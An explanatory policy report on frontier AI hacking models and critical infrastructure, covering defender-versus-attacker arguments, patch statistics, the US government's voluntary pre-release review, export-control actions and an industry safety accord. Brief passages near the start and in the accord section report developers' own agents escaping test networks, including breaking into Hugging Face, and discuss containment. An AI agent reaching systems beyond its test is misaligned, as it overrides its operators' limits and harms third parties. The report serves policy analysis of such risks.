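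Incidents of this kind can also happen after release, because developers keep testing and training models that customers already use. The release date is therefore a rather arbitrary time to check for the risk of harm from a developer's own agents. The danger depends more on what the agents can reach and how soon someone notices that they have left the test. This supports the incident reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation has asked for.

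Government testing can add to the danger. To learn what a model can do, testers have to switch off its safeguards, give it tools and tell it to attack something. The router misconfiguration in Zero Energy only made the test easier, but a similar mistake at the edge of a test network could let an agent reach real systems. A government that wants to examine more models, earlier and more thoroughly, will need containment at least as good as it expects from the developers.

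## Do defenders gain more than attackers from these models?

A model that can find a software flaw for an intruder can also find it for the company that wrote the software. Some security specialists therefore argue that wide access to frontier models makes infrastructure safer. Evidence from 2026 supports this argument fairly well for software that its makers can fix and update themselves. The argument is weaker for waterworks equipment, because defenders have been finding flaws far faster than anyone has been fixing them.

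### The argument for wide access

A software company can run a model on its source code to find and fix flaws before it sells the product, so that attackers never see them. Hans de Vries of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said in May that companies no longer had any reason to plead ignorance of flaws in their own products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software*.

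Repairs also last, and CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* describes a fixed flaw as "a door permanently closed". If models remove old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will eventually have little left to find. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla has argued AI could end the era of zero-days.

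The third part of the argument is that defenders lose more than attackers when a developer restricts a model. Criminals can steal an access key or use a downloadable model, as the ARTEX attackers did, but a small utility or volunteer software project that follows the rules goes without the restricted model. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), a guide for people who maintain open-source software, warns that not every project will get access to the restricted models. But it also reports success with ordinary commercial models, so lacking the best model may hurt defenders less than it seems.

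### What defenders have found

The largest effort is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which in April 2026 gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. After a month they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. It considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

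Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times the number it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison was not controlled, since the code had changed and Mozilla's engineers may have searched harder the second time.

All these figures come from Anthropic or its partners. Anthropic did have reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, check 1,752 flaws from its own separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos had rated all of these flaws high or critical. The reviewers judged 91 percent of them to be real but only 62 percent to be that serious. If the partners' count relied on similar ratings by the model, the number of serious flaws might be closer to 6,000 than 10,000, which would still be a lot.

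The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic now publishes a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered the details. The fingerprint doesn't show that a flaw is serious, and most of the details are still secret.

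OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, gives advanced cyber models to vetted defenders. OpenAI says these defenders include NATO's communications agency, ENISA, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry.

In November ENISA and CERT-EU reported on a review that used several frontier models, some supplied through Daybreak, to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95 percent, or about 84, as genuine. This is better evidence than the companies' own counts, because public agencies ran the review and the maintainers had no obvious reason to overstate the models' accuracy. But the percentage covers only the flaws that maintainers assessed, and it doesn't show how serious they were.

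A smaller Polish case is more relevant to infrastructure. CERT Polska, the national response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the software on MikroTik's network routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes prevented attacks it had already observed. Each network operator still had to install them.

### From a found flaw to a safe water plant

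Suppose a model reports a flaw in an open-source library that a manufacturer has built into a water plant's pump controller. This scenario is realistic, since one flaw on Anthropic's public list is in open62541, a library that industrial machines use to exchange data. Several groups would have to act before the plant was any safer.

Someone first has to reproduce the flaw to check that it is real, and judge how much harm it could do. According to Anthropic (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376, about one in six. The firms confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed, including flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

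The library's maintainers then have to write a patch that removes the flaw without breaking anything else. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer project curl, said in April that junk reports were no longer a problem for curl but that the large number of good ones would make overload worse, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). In July, curl stopped accepting security reports for the rest of the month so its maintainers could recover.

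The controller's manufacturer has to notice the patch, build it into new firmware, test the firmware and tell its customers. If the manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting the controller, the patch won't reach those customers.

Before it can install a patch, a water plant has to learn that it owns the affected controller, test the new firmware and schedule an outage. ENISA (2026) reported that its stakeholders expect more frequent patches to cause more service disruptions, so an operator who installs every patch promptly also takes a risk.

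Most of the public figures stop at the maintainers' patch. Besides Anthropic's, there are three useful sets:

- OpenAI's Patch the Planet, part of Daybreak, pairs the security company Trail of Bits with overworked maintainers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*. Trail of Bits keeps a public count.
- Microsoft and GitHub ran a pilot on six open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how it reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* gives the starting number as 9,791 and adds that every report came with a proposed fix.
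- FuzzingBrain, a team that came fourth in a US government contest for automated bug-finding, went on to search 26 open-source projects, some of them used in industrial systems.

| Effort | Source of the count | Reported | Fixed by maintainers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scan, to November 2 | Anthropic | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet, to August | Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
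| Microsoft and GitHub pilot, to November 15 | Centrum.cz | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| FuzzingBrain | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |

Anthropic's 12 percent probably understates the share of real flaws that maintainers have fixed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Other reports were recent, and Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing some fixes that maintainers did not announce. Even so, at least several hundred confirmed flaws must have been waiting for a patch.

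The two smaller efforts did much better. The number of reports per project doesn't explain this, because the Microsoft and GitHub pilot sent each project about 16 and Anthropic sent about seven. The pilot did part of the maintainers' work by checking every report and proposing a fix. The samples are too small and too different to show that this help caused the better results. If it did, money for checking reports and fixing flaws now helps more than another model that finds flaws.

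Companies that own their code patch it even faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product built on its public models, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in about three weeks. Anthropic says this was largely because the customers were fixing their own software and did not have to wait for volunteers.

Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably leaves out flaws that take longer to patch, because maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

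Installation takes longer. IBM and Red Hat cite a study of flaws in third-party software components with a "remediation half-life" of 358 days, according to Kumari, in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*. After almost a year, in other words, half of the flaws were still there. If owners make repairs at a constant rate, the share they have fixed after $t$ days is

$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/358}$$

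Researchers conventionally publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after a patch appears. Under this formula, owners would have repaired only about 8 percent by then. The study covers business applications, and owners probably patch plant controllers more slowly.

IT contractors are often slow to patch too. In an ENISA survey, 45 percent of companies that manage IT for other organisations took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). A small utility that outsources its IT may depend on such a company.

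### One open route is enough

Attackers need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to check every finding and repair each flaw correctly. CERT-EU adds that attackers don't have to worry about quality control, because if an exploit crashes, they can try another.

Fixing a product's flaws can do little to reduce the risk of attack until most of them are fixed. Suppose a hypothetical product has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding each one. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is over 99 percent. That chance is still 92 percent after the maker fixes 50 flaws, and it falls to 40 percent only after the maker fixes 90.

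However, the example assumes that the maker fixes flaws at random. A defender who searches with the same model as the attacker will tend to find the same flaws, and so fix the ones the attacker was most likely to use. This is the best reason to give defenders a strong model early. A defender with a weaker model may fix the easy flaws but miss the harder ones that an attacker with a stronger model could find.

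Patches also show attackers where a flaw was. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now turn even small public clues into working exploits, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Maintainers of open-source software usually have to make their fixes in public, so a waterworks that updates once a year may stay exposed for months after each fix is published. Finding a flaw in equipment that nobody will ever patch may do more harm than good unless the owner can shield the equipment.

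CERT-EU cites a Google estimate that attackers now exploit flaws an average of seven days before a patch exists, compared with 63 days after disclosure in 2018. The average presumably counts only flaws that attackers did exploit, and zero-days used long before anyone noticed would lower it, so it doesn't mean that a typical flaw is attacked before its patch arrives. When attackers do exploit a flaw before a patch exists, faster patching cannot help, and defenders can only find the flaw earlier or limit what an intruder can do with it.

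### Have more flaws led to more attacks?

So far the flaws that defenders find with AI don't seem unusually dangerous. VulnCheck, a threat intelligence company, counted 1,061 published vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities. But the count covers only the first half of 2026, and it leaves out any flaws that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves, which are the ones that would show whether attackers are gaining.

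In October, researchers disclosed serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and some European governments took their sites offline because they feared they couldn't patch them in time. Seven specialists interviewed by Reuters agreed that defenders had less time than before, but disagreed about whether a wave of successful attacks would follow, according to *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* in The Indian Express. Stenberg thought that models mostly found exotic bugs that are hard to exploit. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, predicted a couple of years in which every week would feel like "the sky is falling".

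Markovic (2026) reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the vulnerabilities discovered by AI let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. This broader figure fits poorly with Stenberg's view. Such flaws are usually the most useful to attackers, though we can't infer much from the category about how hard each one is to exploit.

The PHP flaws did not lead to a catastrophe. According to UA.News' *Palo Alto Networks reports tenfold rise in incidents*, some organisations updated or shut down in time, and some of the flaws were harder to exploit than feared. A government can take a website down for a day at little cost, but a hospital or power company can't do the same with the systems that keep it running. A similar scare in industrial software would therefore be more expensive, even if no attack followed.

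### Can ordinary controls contain the threat?

Many specialists think that organisations can limit the damage with measures they already know. CERT-EU and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre give much the same advice, such as disconnecting systems that don't need the internet. CERT-EU also recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login. Anthropic agrees, and points out that such controls work "without depending on any single patch landing in time".

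This part of the debate is the most useful for operational technology (OT), because the controls protect equipment that nobody will patch. Attackers often reach OT through outdated routers, firewalls and remote-access software, a danger CISA has warned about (Eclipse Foundation, 2026). Owners can update these much more easily than a pump controller, so the RouterOS repairs matter to a plant even if its controllers are never patched.

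Past attacks also support this view. According to CERT-EU, 32 percent of the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with exploits. That made exploits the most common way in, but most intrusions began in other ways, often ones that better login security would hinder. In Monterrey, strong enough passwords stopped an attacker who had Claude's help.

It is hard to get organisations to apply security controls. Specialists have recommended them for many years, yet the attackers in 2026 still found controllers on the open internet. When a CISA team attacked two infrastructure organisations, one of them did not notice. Ordinary controls can probably contain most of the threat at a bank with a full-time security team, but a town that has not put them in place gets no protection from them.

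### Gated access and the small operator

Glasswing and Daybreak are forms of gated access, a compromise between keeping a model secret and selling it to everyone. In June Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

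That is a sensible way to choose the first 200, because one manufacturer that repairs its controller does more good than a thousand waterworks that find the same flaw and can't fix it. But the rule almost by definition leaves out rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Neither Anthropic's June announcement nor OpenAI's account of Daybreak names any of these among its users, and there seems to be no public evidence that many of them have received access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced cyber tools.

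Gating can also mean that some users get security fixes later than others. In *Security and Vendor response*, Karan Saini of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, describes companies that pool the flaws found by frontier models, develop fixes in secret and deliver them to paying subscribers or vetted members before the public. Saini warns that the security of free software will come to depend on subscriptions. The companies reply that attackers can turn a published patch into an exploit within hours. They may be right about the danger, but the customers with the least money and the oldest equipment are then likely to wait longest for fixes.

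It is less clear how much a small operator would gain from access to the model itself. A waterworks seldom has the source code for its controllers, and it has no security staff to sort through the model's findings. A model could still check the utility's firewall settings or read its logs, and publicly available models can already do some of this. Most small utilities would probably benefit more this year from hiring a contractor to take their pump controllers off the open internet than from access to Mythos.

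## How does the US government review models, and what has it done so far?

Since June 2026 the US government has asked developers to let it test the models that are best at hacking before any outsider gets them. Taking part is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, and the White House has not published the detailed framework it finished in August. In June and July, before the framework existed, officials forced one American model off the market and delayed the public release of another. These two cases are the clearest public evidence of how officials use their influence.

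### From reporting duties to a voluntary order

President Biden made the first federal attempt to track frontier models in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to require developers to report on any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They had to tell the government how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found, but they did not need permission to release it. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

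Biden's officials selected models by the computing power used to train them because developers know that figure in advance. But it is a crude proxy for danger, since a developer can make a model much better at hacking without a larger training run. The 2026 order relies on tested ability, which is a more direct measure of danger, but officials can measure it only once the model exists.

In 2024 NIST, the standards agency that houses what is now CAISI, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The agreements remained in effect after Biden's order ended. The Congressional Research Service points out that they did not cover every frontier developer or provide for telling the public about the tests.

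Claude Mythos Preview changed the administration's attitude in April 2026. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order. An early draft would have made pre-release vetting mandatory, and a later one would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump called off the signing on May 21, hours before it was due to happen. On June 2 he signed a voluntary version that limits the government's access to each model to 30 days.

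Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate the next day that the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety" and disputed that anyone had scaled it back (FedScoop, 2026). The second claim is hard to believe, given the change from 90 days to 30.

### What the order asks for

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers model releases. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The order gives CAISI no role of its own, though the three lead agencies must consult its parent, NIST,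 among other bodies.

The order covers models solely for their hacking ability. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't work out by itself whether its model is covered. The voluntary framework therefore has to start with a question:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is still developing counts as covered.
2. If so, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, with protection for trade secrets and security.
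3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who will get the model early so that they can strengthen infrastructure against attack.

The 30 days come before release to the "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' own period with the model. If a developer gave the government access on September 1 for the full 30 days, the partners would get the model on October 1. If public release followed 12 days later, it would fall on October 13, six weeks after the government got access.

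For a power company, the partners' period is probably more useful. During the first 30 days, only the government can use the model to look for flaws, so a company learns nothing unless officials choose to warn it. The joint choice of partners matters for the same reason, although some critics fear officials will use it to favour their friends.

Section 2 of the order also directs CISA to help agencies, states and operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The order provides no new money for these small operators, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes have mostly left out.

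Three days after signing the order, Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The government therefore wants to use these models as well as test them, so early access would be valuable to the NSA even if it never prevented an attack on critical infrastructure.

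### What section 3(c) rules out

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Supporters and critics both quote this sentence, but it only stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers they already have under other laws.

Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. So a developer that thought officials had set up a de facto licence could not sue them for breaking section 3(c). It would have to argue that they had broken some other law.

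The order also doesn't specify what should happen when a test goes badly. If a new model can break into a widely used product, section 3 doesn't direct officials to warn the product's maker or to ask the developer to delay the release. The order creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the same agencies help run. They could pass the finding on through it, but they don't have to.

The Congressional Research Service says the process could also miss a dangerous model if a big developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problem. It warns that storing sensitive details of models and threats in federal systems would give attackers another target.

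### Claude Fable 5 goes dark

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable, its newest frontier model, from public use. It stayed unavailable for 18 or 19 days (accounts differ).

Export controls normally restrict what companies can send abroad, but US rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. A public AI service has many foreign users and can't easily check everyone's nationality, which is presumably why the export control took the model away from Americans as well. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Its legality is also open to doubt, because customers of a hosted model receive its answers but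 never the model itself.

The reason given for the shutdown was vague. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) refers to "security fears". The fears might have been about a weakness in Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic could repair, or about the model's hacking ability, which would be much harder to remove.

The government eventually lifted the ban (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, CNN), but it was just as vague about why. The shutdown may have protected people if Anthropic first had to fix a real weakness, but if officials simply changed their minds, customers lost the model for almost three weeks and gained nothing. A short public explanation from the Commerce Department would have made clear which of these happened.

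A separate dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department makes the government's motives harder to judge. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and harsh critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

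The Fable case was a recall rather than a pre-release review, since the model was already on sale. The recall succeeded in making the model unavailable because Anthropic runs Fable on machines it controls.

### GPT-5.6 waits for approval

Two weeks later, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6, which it had planned for June 26. After the company showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed and told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could.

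On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. The restricted period had lasted about 12 days.

Since June 12, Lee (2026) had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic or starting a policy for the whole industry. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, he concluded from the GPT-5.6 case that the policy was industry-wide. The case does suggest that the government was willing to restrain Anthropic's biggest rival too, which weakens the theory that the Fable shutdown was motivated only by a grudge. But the government treated the two companies differently. It sent OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic a legal order after its own.

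The rollout was much like the procedure in the order. The government saw the model first, then selected partners, then the public. But the agencies had until August to write the framework, so nobody outside government could have known what standard GPT-5.6 had to meet. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking, which is below the top of its scale, so officials stepped in before a model had reached the top rating.

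### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse

The order's other main product is an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that they are real and help distribute patches. The White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle on July 14, 12 days after the deadline, and claimed that it was already receiving and ranking flaws.

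Gold Eagle is supposed to prevent duplicate reports of the same flaw, which may arise when several groups scan the same popular software with the same model. A senior official told CNN that engineers from industry and government were working to sort the flaws and fix the most important ones first. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University helped build the system that receives reports, and officials plan to search for flaws with closed models, including Mythos.

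This is a sensible use of effort because maintainers already have more findings than they can handle. A maintainer with time to fix five flaws this month needs to know which five matter most to the power grid.

SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a way to coordinate work, with no power to order fixes. CyberScoop reported that the Treasury would manage it, but according to SC Media the administration had not specified who would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. The data need protection because attackers would want to steal a ranked list of unpatched flaws in American infrastructure.

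Money is also a problem. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request.

The White House promised that Gold Eagle would enable patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called such promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. The launch announcement doesn't give figures for flaws received or repaired. The most useful figure would be the number of flaws operators had fixed in working equipment because of a Gold Eagle warning.

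### The framework nobody outside can read

In late July it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The agencies met their August 1 deadline. On August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

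Most of what is publicly known about the framework's scope comes from leaks. According to Semafor, people familiar with the framework told Politico that it covers only American developers' top products and exempts cheaper AI software. Three sources told Axios that it applies to closed models and exempts open-source ones. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relayed the Axios report, added that the developer must host the model in a secure environment during the review and that the developer's employees face limits on using the model for 30 days.

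If these leaks are right, the framework would exempt open models, whose release nobody can undo. The order makes no such exception and defines covered models by hacking ability alone. The framework would also restrict how a developer's own staff can use a model, while the order contains no limits on staff. These restrictions might reduce the risk of a leak or an accident, but they would make the review considerably more burdensome for a company that uses its newest model to build the next one.

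Developers did not all get the same chance to read the framework. The White House said it had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic, but open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A company that has read the framework can plan its launch around it, while a smaller one that hasn't may not learn that its model is covered until an official contacts it.

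Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, requested the records and then sued for them. In September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), who saw them, called the framework "very partly" revealed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, so the pages seem to contain little about how the review works. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

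Britain's AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, so the American framework has not blocked all foreign testing of new models before release. It might still affect when foreign testers get access, since AISI got the model only days before the public did.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would be obvious candidates for American review, but outsiders generally can't tell which models the NSA has examined since August or what it found. With a classified benchmark, the public would not normally see American results like those AISI publishes.

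### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train their models to pass them or to stay just under the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks worry American officials most. Detailed results could also help hackers find unpatched flaws.

Semafor's columnist thinks critics expect too much from the framework. He agrees that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence, and points out that the government doesn't approve medicines by secret methods. But he argues that the government has no method to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe and private companies know more about the subject than the government does. In his view, the review mainly gives the government early knowledge of what is coming. That knowledge could help with both attack and defence, and a government would want to keep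 it private.

This is probably a fair description of what the NSA wants from the review. It also weakens the public case for the review, because knowledge that the government keeps private does not help water utilities.

None of these reasons justifies keeping the whole framework secret. The White House could publish who decides, how long each step takes, whether open models are exempt and how a developer can dispute a decision, without revealing any test questions. AISI describes its cyber ranges and reports how many times each model succeeded, but leaves out details that would help an attacker.

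### Is it licensing in fact?

Critics with very different politics say the government has created a licence while denying it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right that generally favours new technology, argued in June that the order would lead to involuntary preapproval, and it saw the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases as proof. The Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion in August. (Conner wrote that article as well as the one in October, so the two are not independent.)

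*New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, explains how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory without any change to its text. A developer that refuses to take part risks attention from the national-security agencies and damage to its reputation. After June 12, developers also knew that the government could take their products off the market.

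Under an ordinary licence, a company may not sell a product until an authority agrees. The GPT-5.6 launch comes close to that. OpenAI was ready to release the model to everyone, but waited because officials asked it to and went ahead after they approved. What would have happened if OpenAI had refused is unknown, but it had good reason to comply because it had seen what happened to Fable two weeks earlier.

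The Fable case fits the label less well, because governments take dangerous products off the market in many industries where sellers need no licence, such as toys. Both cases also came before the framework, when officials had no agreed procedure and improvised. Officials may have behaved differently since August.

So "licensing in fact" seems a fair description of June and July, but it is unproven for the months since. A developer could settle the matter by releasing a covered model after officials had asked it to wait, though no developer has an obvious reason to try. If nothing happened to the company, the scheme would be voluntary in practice too.

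One reason developers might prefer a real licence is that a licensing law would normally give them published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. CNN reported that the industry was calling for more consistent regulation after what it called a "seemingly haphazard" few weeks.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September many people were more worried about developers' own agents, such as those that had broken into Hugging Face during a test. On September 29 Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the name he prefers for AI. The accord is voluntary, and the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles,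 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The announcement, reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), includes infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations among the groups the Force is supposed to deal with.

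The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend what role the government should play. The deadline is February 1, 2027, if counted from the announcement. The Force will also examine how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and how agencies could respond better with their existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the Force's charter.

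*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that by October 16 the Force had started work and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Reports of incidents like the Hugging Face attack could fill a gap. An official warning is weaker than a legal duty with a deadline, but after the Fable shutdown a developer would be unwise to ignore it.

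The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. It will coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits that involve AI and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Executive Order 14409 had already told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI. The threat of prosecution may deter criminals in the United States, but it is unlikely to deter an Iranian military unit.

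On December 3, administration officials met the six companies to set dates for the accord. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed that by December 31 they would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will ensure their models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They committed to have minimum standards for these controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

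These promises cover how companies control their models, including unreleased ones, so they address a danger the 30-day review was not designed for. But each company will hire its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts, and an auditor that wants to keep a client may be slow to report bad news. The accord would be much more convincing if auditors had to send serious findings to the government as well as to the board. For a utility, the first sign that the accord works may be an auditor's report that a test network had no route to the internet.

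## Would more scrutiny slow innovation or weaken the US against China?

A 30-day review would probably do little harm to American developers, as long as it stays at 30 days and their own staff can keep using the model. It is harder to answer critics who distrust officials who use secret criteria, or who doubt that agencies can test models well. A ban on release would also raise a free-speech problem that a voluntary review mostly avoids.

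### Why Trump dropped the May draft

On May 21 Trump told reporters he had called off the signing because the order "could have been a blocker" for the economy, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*. He added that the US was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

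David Sacks reportedly did the most to change Trump's mind. Three officials had briefed Sacks that week, and he had indicated that he could accept the order, though he wanted a shorter review. Late on Wednesday he began raising objections. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling even his own staff, according to a senior official cited in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. The Post's sources said Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied Trump. Musk replied that he had spoken to Trump only after the decision and did not know what the order contained, the Greek news site Enikos reported.

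Sacks argued that companies would treat a voluntary review as compulsory, that it could delay even small updates, that a later administration could abuse it, and that it would help China. But OpenAI's Chris Lehane broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut its 90-day window to 14 days.

The version Trump signed in June has a shorter window but is otherwise much the same. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called it a "minor win" for the tech industry and concluded that Sacks had won the battle but "lost the war". If Cooksey is right, most of the May objections apply to the order now in force.

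### A month's delay

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and the leader typically stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

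The 30-day window is about three fifths of that lead, and the 90 days in the May draft would have been nearly twice as long as the lead. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would make review mandatory, with 30 days for the evaluation and a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. With the extension, a review could also outlast a typical lead.

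These comparisons make the delay look worse than it is. If the government holds every leading model for the same 30 days, a developer's new model and the rival model that later overtakes it both arrive a month late, so the developer's lead lasts as long as before. The developer loses part of its lead only if officials spend longer reviewing its model than its rivals' models, or don't review its rivals' models at all. Equal treatment therefore matters more to developers than the exact number of days.

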